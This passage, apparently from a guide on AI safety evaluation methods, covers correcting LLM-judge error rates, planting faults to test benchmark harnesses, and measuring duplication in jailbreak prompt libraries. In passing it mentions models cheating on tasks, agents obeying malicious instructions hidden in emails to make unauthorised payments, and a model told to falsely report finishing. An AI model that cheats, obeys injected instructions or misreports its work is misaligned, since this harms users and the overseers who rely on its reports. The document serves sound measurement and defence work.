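| Rank correlation, judge and experts (95% interval) | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.88) | 0.63 (0.38 to 0.79) |
| Agreement among experts | 0.91 | 0.85 |

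The last row is an intraclass correlation, which falls when raters put items in a different order or use different parts of the scale. It was only 0.51 between the judge and the experts' average on both tests. The experts also used the scale differently from each other, as one was consistently stricter and scored in steps of five.

The judge's higher defense scores made the models look safer than the experts' scores did, because a high defense score means that a model resisted well. But its higher harm scores made them look more dangerous, because a high harm score means that an answer would be more useful to an attacker.

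Subtracting a constant would not fix the defense scores, because the judge's average error varied between classes. It scored conversations that it classed as safe 17 points higher than the experts did on average, borderline ones 31 points higher, and unsafe ones 40 points higher. For a single conversation, the judge's score could be expected to fall anywhere from 28 points below the experts' score to 75 points above it. A pass mark based on the experts' scale therefore can't be applied to the judge's scores.

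Jin and colleagues retain only their claims about how the models rank. Some of these are well supported, such as GPT-5.5 defending better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 for defense and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73.3, and a panel of five other judges ranked the 12 models almost identically. The judge overrated weak defenses most, so the real gap between the two models is probably larger. Claims about the Claude Opus models are harder to interpret because their service returned empty responses in more than two thirds of turns, and the scoring counted these as successful defenses. When only conversations without empty responses were counted, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 89.9 to 69.4.

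The harm rankings are much weaker. All 12 models scored within 8.6 points of each other, and GPT-4o mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other judges did. For other families, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. A bias of five or six points towards one family could reorder most of the list. The correlation of 0.63 is weak evidence for the rankings because it was calculated on 50 individual answers, about four per model, rather than on the models' averages.

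The absolute harm scores are unreliable. When Jin and colleagues converted the judge's scores to the experts' scale, the models' scores fell from 69–78 to 51–56. It is more defensible to claim that one model's compliant answers are somewhat more severe than those of an earlier model in the same family, because any bias towards that family affects both.

### Correcting a flagged rate

If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity of a judge that gives yes/no verdicts, it can correct the judge's count of yes verdicts. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. When a judge checks for harmful content, for example, the answers it flags include both harmful ones and harmless ones flagged by mistake.

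flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented jailbreak test, the flagged rate was 6%, sensitivity was 40% and specificity was 95.8%. The formula gives (0.06 + 0.958 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.958 − 1), or 5%, which matches the experts' count.

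Small errors in specificity matter a great deal when harm is rare. The next table assumes a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True rate if the judge flags 1% | True rate if the judge flags 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| 99.0% | 0% | 3.8% |

With a specificity of 99.5%, the judge overstates the lower rate and understates the higher one, because false alarms outnumber missed cases when the true rate is below about 2.4% and the reverse is true above it. One model appears to misbehave four times as often as the other in the uncorrected scores, but seven times as often after correction. At a specificity of 99.0%, false alarms alone would account for every flag at the lower rate.

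Some published cheating rates are now so low that a grader's false alarms alone could produce them. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. If Gray Swan's grader had a specificity of 99.2%, it would produce the same 0.8% rate for a model that never cheated. To rule that out with 95% confidence, a team would need to check about 375 honest runs and find no false alarms.

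At such low rates, it is often easier for people to read every flagged output. In 10,000 runs, a flag rate of 0.8% gives 80 flags. If people confirm 30 of them, the team knows the model cheated in at least 0.3% of runs. If the grader's sensitivity is 80%, dividing by it raises the estimate to about 0.4%. The team still needs labels on unflagged runs to estimate the sensitivity.

### How labels affect the uncertainty

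Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges and show how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. Their approximate variance for the corrected rate θ is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of the n outputs that were flagged, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. The team estimated Se and Sp from m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs with human labels. The three terms in the numerator represent the uncertainty in p, Sp and Se.

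Suppose the judge flags 1% of 10,000 outputs as harmful, and the team has human labels for 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected rate is 0.63%, but its standard error is 0.64 percentage points. About 96% of the variance comes from the specificity, which is estimated from a single false alarm among the 200 harmless outputs. Testing another 10,000 outputs would barely reduce the standard error, but labelling 2,000 harmless outputs instead of 200 would reduce it to 0.23 points.

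Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten labels of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels. When harm is rare, most of these should go to harmless outputs. But a pilot of ten would not reveal a false alarm rate of 0.5%, so teams measuring rare harm need a larger one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction in a study of scientific reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 human-labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Its false alarm rate was therefore 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. Their confidence intervals also accounted for uncertainty in the miss and false alarm rates,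 and for many pairs coming from the same paper.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses human labels on a random sample of the outputs to estimate the judge's average error, then uses that estimate to correct the judge's average score over the full set. It does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

In another invented run, the judge flags 6.0% of 10,000 answers as harmful. Experts label a random sample of 500 and find 25 harmful (5.0%), while the judge flags 32 of the same 500 (6.4%). The judge's rate on the sample is 1.4 points too high, so subtracting 1.4 points from its 6.0% rate on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 4.6%.

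The same calculation can start from the human labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this again gives 5.0% + (6.0% − 6.4%) = 4.6%. The sample contained a slightly higher share of flagged answers than the full set, so the method lowers the human estimate. With λ = 0, the method uses only the human labels. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

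That refinement is important for poor judges. In the invented example, the 500 human labels alone give a standard error of about 0.97 percentage points. Adding the judge, which has a sensitivity of 40%, with λ = 1 increases it to 1.2 points. The best λ, about 0.3, gives an estimate of 4.9% with a standard error of 0.92 points, hardly better than ignoring the judge. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would reduce the standard error to about 0.54 points, which would otherwise take more than three times as many human labels.

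*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studied both methods for LLM judges. Fiedler (2026) summarises its results in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reporting that PPI++ was more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes/no verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next. Most earlier versions assume that the team chooses what to label without looking at previous results.

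The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when a team reuses old labels, because it relies on the judge's two error rates and not on how common harm was in the labelled sample. Suppose the invented judge's error rates stay the same but the true rate of harm rises from 5% to 20%. The judge now flags 11.4% of answers. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract the judge's average error on the old sample, +1 point, and give 10.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 20%.

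### When corrections fail

That advantage disappears if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes between models. In an invented comparison, 4% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's are harmful. The judge's specificity is 99.5% for both, but it catches 90% of A's harmful answers and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B tends to write stories. (As Eiras and colleagues found, style alone can cause a difference of this kind.)

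| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Flagged rate | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Correcting both models with A's error rates makes the more harmful model look safer, and even slightly increases the false gap.

Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler measured the judges' quality with *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and is also the denominator of the correction. A J of 1 is perfect, and a J of 0 means that the judge flags true cases and non-cases at the same rate.

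| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The corrections worked relatively well in mathematics. In biology, where J differed much more between the models, a comparison using shared error rates gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction. A low J makes this worse because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was less accurate than no correction.

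Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. Checking that difference requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing labels across models. J is also not enough when harms are rare. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a J of 0.79, higher than any in the table, but it flags about 1% of harmless outputs, so a flagged rate of 1% could mean there were no harmful outputs at all.

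Too few labels can also make the correction unusable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from only three human-labelled negatives, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Replacing a negative rate with zero makes the result look more sensible but does not show that the behaviour never occurs. The team should report the full interval or collect more labels.

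For an important comparison, it may be better to have people grade both models' outputs directly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tried to correct a judge whose errors affected one side of a comparison more than the other. The correction moved the result in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the corrected result to replace direct human ratings of paired outputs. The judge can still help select outputs for people to read, while the published difference comes from the human ratings.

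## Testing the harness with known answers and planted faults

Human labels can show that a judge misreads answers, but they rarely test the code around the judge. A harness can load the wrong data, read a verdict from the wrong field or divide by the wrong total, and the published score will be wrong even if the judge made no mistakes.

Developers usually test software by comparing what it does with what it should do. Scoring code is hard to test this way because it defines what counts as success. If it passes a bad submission, no other part of the benchmark can catch the mistake. Chen (2026) argues in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that such errors stay hidden because the faulty component is also the one that should have detected them.

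*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues reported for 57 open-source harnesses. Scoring errors made up 8.3%, probably an undercount, because users notice a crash but can easily overlook a plausible wrong score. A bug in the harness LM Eval gave one model nearly perfect marks on a whole set of summarisation tasks, which a user discovered by comparing them with published results. LM Eval's code for BBQ, a test of social bias, identified the answers meaning "unknown" by fixed positions in a list, so on a dataset with a different layout it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without raising an error. "Unknown" is often the unbiased answer in BBQ, so this kind of bug can distort a bias score.

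### Known-answer controls

A *known-answer control* is a submission whose correct verdict the team already knows. Three controls catch many common faults:

- An empty submission must fail.
- The benchmark's own reference solution must pass.
- A correct answer in an accepted alternative form, such as "1,000" for "1000", must pass.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran the first two controls on 481 coding tasks. The reference solution passed every task and the empty submission passed none. In *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of collaboration between agents, all 48 reference solutions passed and none of the untouched starting states did. But Bhadra (2026) found in *GateTruth* that one of the 50 reference designs in RTLLM v2.0, a chip design benchmark, fails its own test, so a model that reproduced that design exactly would also fail.

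A grader that accepts any non-empty submission would still pass these controls, because it would reject the empty submission and accept the reference. Shahidi and colleagues therefore tested their LLM grader with several other bad submissions on 142 coding tasks. The grader always passed the code that developers had merged, and it never passed a patch that only added a comment, a patch written for another task, or padding of the same size as the real change. Patches containing only the first half of the changed files passed 8% to 28% of the time. The paper doesn't give the rate at which these partial patches should pass, so it isn't clear whether 28% is too lenient.

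The researchers also replaced the grader with deliberately broken ones to see whether their rules for accepting a benchmark would reject them. The first rule required stronger models to pass more tasks than weaker ones, and the second required every pass rate to be between 10% and 85%. The real grader missed the first rule's required margins on this small set of 52 tasks, so the researchers used a relaxed version of that rule, which they had chosen in advance.

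| Grader | Pass rates of the four models | Average scores in the expected order? |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 64–73% | Yes |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 90–96% | Yes |
| Reads the code but has no reference solution | 90–100% | Yes |
| Scores only the length of the code | 54–65% | Partly |
| Uses a pass mark of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | Yes |
| Uses reference solutions from other tasks | 0% | No |

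The relaxed rules rejected all five broken graders. But a grader that did not use the code ranked the models correctly, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that a grader works. Only the 85% limit ruled that grader out, and the grader would have met both rules with a pass mark of 94.

A more direct control for this weakness is to have the model falsely claim success. In a separate 40-task test, Shahidi and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to make no edits and then report that it had finished. Its pass rate fell from 76% to 0%, as it should have.

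### Planting faults in submissions

*Fault injection* extends the same idea to many more cases. A tester makes small deliberate errors and counts how many the checks catch. Software engineers have tested programs this way since the 1970s, usually calling it *mutation testing*.

Planting faults in correct submissions tests the grader, which should fail every faulty copy. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips. KernelBench's official check runs each program on a few random inputs and tolerates small differences from the reference output. The check missed 16.9% of 7,384 planted faults, each detectable with at least one valid input.

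For example, the correct output for one task is a list of 393,216 numbers that average about 0.0000025, but the check tolerates errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes. More random inputs of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the correct numbers would always be far smaller than the tolerance.

Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. When Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that tries inputs of widely varying size, it rejected correct programs 107 times because ordinary rounding differences became too large. Checking a test suite therefore requires correct submissions as well as broken ones.

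Planted defects can also test an LLM judge's rubric. In an example from *Mubric* (2026), a response with a planted defect scored 100, the same as the reference. After the researchers made the rubric more explicit about what the code had to do, the defective response scored 88.46 and the reference still scored 100.

### Chen's eight checks

Chen planted faults in the grader to test whether a set of checks would detect them. The grader came from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The agent replies and uses tools to change a company's database. An episode (one complete conversation) succeeds if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's replies contain the required text.

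Five of Chen's checks concern the state of the database:

1. Scoring an episode must not change the database.
2. Scoring it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
3. The verdict must not depend on the order in which the harness scores episodes.
4. If scoring crashes partway through, the grader must restore the database and report the error.
5. When the session ends, the database must still be as the agent left it, and the record must contain no extra actions.

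The other three are known-answer controls:

1. An episode in which the agent does nothing must fail, and so must one in which it gives the required text without making the required changes.
2. The reference solution must pass.
3. An accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass.

Chen then wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader, covering seven kinds of fault, and ran each on tau-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial set of tasks. This gave 63 combinations. In 57 of them, Chen could show that the faulty grader behaved differently from the correct one, and the checks caught 54 of those.

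| Planted fault | Caught | Check that no other could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 of 9 | Agent does nothing |
| Restores the database only if scoring succeeds | 9 of 9 | Scoring crashes |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | 9 of 9 | None |
| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | 9 of 9 | Scoring order |
| Always passes the episode | 6 of 9 | Agent does nothing |
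| Ignores the database | 7 of 7 | Agent does nothing |
| Rejects alternative spellings | 5 of 5 | Alternative spelling |

All three misses involved the same faulty version, once on each target. That version suppressed its own errors, so the crash check recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A team should therefore investigate any check that could not run, rather than count it as passed.

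The checks raised no false alarms on the repaired grader. Four of the eight were redundant in this experiment because other checks caught the same faults. Even so, Chen recommends that every harness of this kind automatically score a finished episode twice and confirm that the database is still as the agent left it. These two checks need no reference solution and no model calls.

### The tau-bench reset fault

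Chen's checks can detect a real fault that had affected Chen's own earlier experiments. When an episode ends, tau-bench's scoring function does the following:

1. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the database that the agent left.
2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution to find out what the result should have been.
3. It compares the two hashes and returns the correct verdict.
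4. It leaves the reference solution's result in the database.

The benchmark's own runner uses that verdict and does not read the database again, so the fault does not affect it. But Chen's harness scored each episode again after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's result, so the second scoring compared that result with itself. Even an episode in which the agent only said goodbye passed the database check. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to tau-bench and the second reading to the harness.

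Chen could not reproduce the 4,320 original episodes because the provider did not offer fixed model versions or a way to repeat the random choices. Instead, Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, and all 33,402 tool responses matched the recordings exactly. Another 137 episodes provided a second test because they had reached the step limit and never triggered the fault, and the replay gave all of them their original verdicts.

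The number of database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 episodes changed from success to failure, and none changed from failure to success.

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

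After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third. It had led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.28 points, well within the uncertainty, but was now 8.8 points behind (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The two best Qwen models are still too close to separate. The fault had passed nearly everything, which hid a real difference between agents, at least on the 30 tasks in the experiment.

### Tools that don't do what they report

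Checking the database is only useful if the agent's tools change it as documented. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the documented and actual behaviour of 34 tools in four benchmarks. For the three benchmarks where they could automate this, they turned each documented behaviour into a rule, called the tool in a fresh environment and compared the data before and after. They confirmed seven faults in tools and one in a grader.

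MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark returns a message that the request "executed successfully" but changes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader then treats the success message as evidence that the action happened. The published success rates for these actions, which reach 71.33%, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request, not whether any record changed.

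A second case comes from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. One tool adds mobile data to a phone line, and its documentation requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. Bellibatlu and colleagues added steps to the reference solutions for 1,120 tasks, suspending the line before adding data and reactivating it afterwards. The grader gave full marks on all 1,120 tasks with the faulty tool, but failed all of them with a repaired tool that refused to add data to a suspended line.

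The grader therefore rewarded an action that the benchmark's documentation forbids. The researchers built these cases to trigger the fault, so the result doesn't show how often real agents benefit from it. When they replayed ten unmodified reference solutions, none triggered the tau2-bench faults they were testing.

The audit covered all 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data. At least five did not behave as documented. For example, cancelling a calendar event is supposed to stop it from appearing, but searches still return it.

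The automatic checker was much less sensitive to planted faults than these findings might suggest. Of 51 faults the researchers planted in real tools, it detected 11 and missed 33. The other seven runs were untestable or ended in an error. In 29 of the misses, a rule covered the fault but none of the researchers' test calls revealed any change in behaviour, so some of those faults may have been harmless. A clean result from this checker is therefore weak evidence that a tool works. Its alarms are more informative, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like faults.

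### Faults that nobody thought to plant

Planted faults show only how well checks detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Chen wrote both the checks and the faulty graders, so the result of 54 out of 57 does not estimate what share of unknown faults the checks would catch. The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of faults. KernelBench's official check missed 8.7% of planted arithmetic errors but 78.6% of numerical precision errors. A team that planted only arithmetic errors would have reported a miss rate about half the overall one.

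Real bugs can be harder to catch than planted ones. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the software that runs agents. The study's automatically generated tests caught 43 of them (17.2%), and the best competing method caught two. Those bugs were not in evaluation harnesses, so the rate may be different there, but it shows why the detection rate for planted faults needs to be compared with the rate for past bugs.

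A detection target can also distort the tests. Bhadra required each test in a new chip-design benchmark to catch at least 95% of planted faults. All 60 appeared to at first, but only 46 did after two corrections to the measurement. Seven of the ten tests that Bhadra had revised specifically to reach the target were among those that fell short. Part of the apparent improvement had come from wrongly excluding some undetected faults as harmless. A report on planted faults should list every exclusion and explain why it was made.

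Outsiders can't run these checks on some benchmarks. Chen tried the method on a second, independently built benchmark but could not calculate a detection rate. The benchmark creates the correct final state only while running its own evaluation, and Chen could not reconstruct it from the recorded tool calls. Without that state, Chen could not reliably test whether a correct solution would pass. Bhadra could not audit NVIDIA's chip-design benchmark CVDP because its public release omits the reference solutions to keep them out of training data. In such cases, the benchmark's developers can run the checks and publish the results.

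### How a harness fault can hide a safety failure

False passes made agents look more capable in Chen's experiments. They would make agents look safer in a safety test, where a pass means the agent did no harm.

Suppose a team tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in emails. In 30 of 200 episodes, the agent makes a payment the user did not authorise. The grader looks for such payments by comparing the final account database with the expected one. If the harness repeats Chen's second scoring, it compares the expected database with itself and reports a failure rate of 0% instead of 15%. The developers may have little reason to investigate, because 0% is the result they hoped for.

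Tools that only appear to act could hide harm in a similar way. A safety test that used MedAgentBench's tools and searched the medical records for dangerous changes would find none, no matter what the agent had ordered.

To catch these faults, the team can replace the agent with a script that makes the unauthorised payment in every episode. The harness should report a failure rate of 100% for this script and 0% for a second script that never makes the payment. Both scripts have to run through the whole harness, including the end of the session, because tau-bench's scoring function returns the right verdict when it is called only once. If the team hasn't run the first script, a reported rate of 0% is poor evidence that the agent never made an unauthorised payment.

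The team in the invented jailbreak test could do the same with a script that returns stored answers. The script would give plainly harmful answers to 50 of the 200 requests and refuse the other 150, so the success rate should be 25%. If the judge returned no verdict on 20 of the harmful answers and the code counted those as harmless, the rate would be 15%. A script that only refused would not reveal this error, because the rate would be 0% with or without it.

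## Measuring overlap between prompt and method libraries

The 95% interval for the invented jailbreak test, from about 3.5% to 10%, depends on the assumption that the 200 requests are unrelated. If the set really consists of 40 requests, each in five wordings, a model that refuses one wording will usually refuse the other four, so the test provides much less information than 200 unrelated requests would. Checks on the judge and the harness can't reveal this overlap, because every verdict and total may be correct.

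Overlap can occur in the *prompt library* (the test prompts) or in the *method library* (the attacks, defenses or elicitation techniques that a team applies to them). It takes four forms:

| Overlap | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicate prompts within one library | The interval is too narrow, and repeated topics get extra weight |
| Prompts shared by several benchmarks | The same evidence counts more than once |
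| Test prompts that also helped to build a method, defense or grader | Whatever the team built with them may look better than it would on new prompts |
| One technique under several names | The test seems to cover more techniques than it does |

### Detecting repeated text

A team can search for overlap in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. *Normalized exact match.* Convert every prompt to lower case, remove spaces and punctuation, and look for identical strings.
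2. *Character shingles.* Cut each prompt into short overlapping runs of characters, and measure how many runs two prompts have in common.
3. *Embeddings.* Have a language model turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists, usually by cosine similarity (1 means that they point in the same direction).
4. *Source tracing.* Find out where each library's prompts came from, and compare the library with those sources.

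Exact matching misses most near-duplicates. In FUSE, the framework for dangerous capabilities, Jin and colleagues checked the 200 queries that measure harm. No two were identical after normalization, but the most similar pair scored 0.974 on the shingle measure.

That measure is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shingles that two prompts share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

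J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jin and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed the spaces, and used shingles of eight characters. "Explain how to pick a lock" becomes "explainhowtopickalock", which has 21 characters and therefore 14 shingles. The first two are "explainh" and "xplainho". The table compares this request with three others.

| Second request | Shared shingles | Different shingles in total | Jaccard similarity |
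|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to pick a padlock | 10 | 21 | 0.48 |
| Explain how to fit a lock | 5 | 22 | 0.23 |
| What is the way to open a lock without its key | 0 | 43 | 0 |

The padlock request is nearly the same as the original but scores just under 0.50, the lower of the two thresholds in the FUSE check. Short prompts are especially sensitive to small edits because one changed character can alter eight shingles. The last request has the same aim as the original but scores zero, lower than a harmless question about fitting a lock.

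Embeddings are better at finding paraphrases. Souly and colleagues used them to assemble StrongREJECT from earlier libraries, going through the candidate prompts from longest to shortest and adding each one only if it was not too similar to any already accepted. Embeddings can also give high similarity to prompts that share a topic but contain different requests, so a person should read the borderline pairs.

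Comparing every pair is easy for 200 prompts, which form 19,900 pairs, but harder for 43,000, which form more than 900 million. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used a pool of 43,000 prompts to study safety in reasoning models. It checked them for overlap using MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short fingerprints and compares only the prompts that are likely to match.

### Why a similarity threshold needs a baseline

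A similarity score of 0.8 can mean a near-copy on one measure and almost nothing on another. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, presented a defense that adjusts a model's internal state to make refusals more likely. They derived the adjustment from one library of harmful and harmless prompts and tested it on another, JailbreakBench, so they checked whether the two were too similar.

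| Sets compared | Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to build the defense and JailbreakBench | Words, with rare words weighted more heavily (TF-IDF) | 0.038 |
| Prompts used to build the defense and JailbreakBench | Embeddings from the model BERT | 0.768 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts within JailbreakBench | Embeddings from the model BERT | 0.840 |

A similarity of 0.768 does not by itself show serious overlap, because the harmful and harmless prompts in the last row are even more similar to each other. This is partly because *JailbreakBench* (2024) matched each harmless prompt to the topic of a harmful one. A team that treated everything above 0.8 as a duplicate would have grouped requests that a model should refuse with requests that it should answer.

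Shen and colleagues concluded that their two libraries were sufficiently distinct. The baseline supports that conclusion for the libraries overall, but a single figure can't rule out a few copied prompts. Finding those requires computing each test prompt's highest similarity to any item in the other library.

Distinct questions on the same topic make another useful baseline. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts about political campaigns in AdvBench and in *LJ-Bench*, their own benchmark of questions about crime. Similarity between prompts reached 0.98 within AdvBench but no more than 0.71 within LJ-Bench, whose questions they had written by hand to be distinct. The gap is informative because both libraries went through the same comparison, but a team could not use 0.71 as a threshold for Shen and colleagues' BERT scores.

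In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted how many prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench had a near match elsewhere in the same library. As a baseline from outside safety testing, they did the same for equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows their results at a similarity threshold of 0.85.

| Library | Prompts with a near match | GSM8K sample of the same size |
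|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 89% | About 6% |
| HarmBench | 16% | 3.5% |

At a stricter threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts still had a near match, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. These results are more convincing evidence of duplication than those at 0.85, where some matches could reflect common phrasing rather than a repeated request. Many AdvBench prompts share an opening such as "Write a tutorial", while mathematics problems describe varied situations. Harmless requests with the same phrasing as AdvBench would have been a better baseline for separating common phrasing from duplication.

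The share of prompts with a match is also larger than the share a team would remove, because the team would keep one prompt from each group of near-duplicates. In the FUSE check, 48 of the 200 queries belonged to such a group, and a team that kept one from each group would remove 38. The duplicate rate is therefore 24% by Golchin and Wetter's way of counting and 19% by Jin and colleagues'.

### Effective sample size

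The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would give the same precision as a set containing related items. For prompts in groups of equal size, it comes from the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of prompts / design effect

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ measures how much more alike the verdicts are within a group than between groups. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all prompts in a group always get the same verdict. With a flag rate of 6% and a ρ of 0.8, a judge that has flagged one wording of a request has about an 81% chance of flagging another.

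For 200 prompts in groups of five, with ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the effective sample size is 200 / 4.2, or about 48. This widens the hypothetical team's interval from 3.5–10% to about 2–17%, which is too wide to support a decision about a 5% limit.

Writing more versions of the same requests would barely help. If the team wrote 50 versions of each of its 40 requests, for 2,000 prompts in total, and ρ stayed the same, the effective sample size would rise from 48 to 50.

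Jin and colleagues found near-duplicate queries in only one source, ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Its 66 queries formed 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. Counting one query per group leaves 162 effectively unique queries out of 200, so they report that intervals that treat all 200 as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor would be right if each group counted once in the average, but the harm scores are averaged over all the answers, so the group of 12 counts 12 times. For groups of unequal size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of prompts. In FUSE this is 486 / 200, or 2.43. If answers within a group always received the same score, the 200 queries would carry as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The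 published factor of 1.11 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16. Text similarity alone can't determine which factor is closer to the truth, because ρ depends on the scores.

Applying many attacks to the same request also creates groups of related prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, with 24 original requests for each type of harm and results for 11 attacks. If every attack were applied to every request, each type of harm would have 264 attack prompts. With a ρ of 0.3 between attacks on the same request, they would provide only as much information as 66 independent prompts. Maple and colleagues give this reuse of requests as one reason for withholding each model's results by type of harm until they can publish adequate margins of error.

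A team doesn't need to estimate ρ to get a better interval. It can use *grouped resampling*:

1. Put related prompts into groups, for example all wordings of one request.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
3. Keep every prompt in each group drawn, and calculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

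To compare two models, the team calculates the difference between them in each round, using the same groups for both. The method is unreliable with few groups, and it corrects only for relationships the team has identified. If prompts are related both by request and by attack, grouping them by request alone can still make the interval too narrow.

### When duplicates change the average

Jin and colleagues state that duplication does not shift the expected average, but Golchin and Wetter argue that it can inflate safety scores. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the model treats the repeated requests differently from the others.

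A hypothetical library of 200 prompts has 20 requests in five wordings each and 100 requests in one wording. The success rate across all prompts is the same in each row of the table, but the rate changes when each request counts once.

| Success rate on repeated requests | Success rate on other requests | All 200 prompts | Each request counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 10% | 15.3% |
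| 18% | 2% | 10% | 4.7% |

When repetition is unrelated to the model's behaviour, as in the first row, the average is right and only the interval is wrong. If the model refuses the repeated requests more reliably than the rest, duplicates make it look safer than it is. In the last row, duplicates make the model look more dangerous than it is.

The second row is plausible for AdvBench, since developers have probably trained their models thoroughly to refuse its many requests for bomb-making instructions. But duplicate counts can't establish the direction of the error. A team can determine it by scoring the same stored answers twice, once with every prompt weighted equally and once with each group of duplicates weighted as one prompt.

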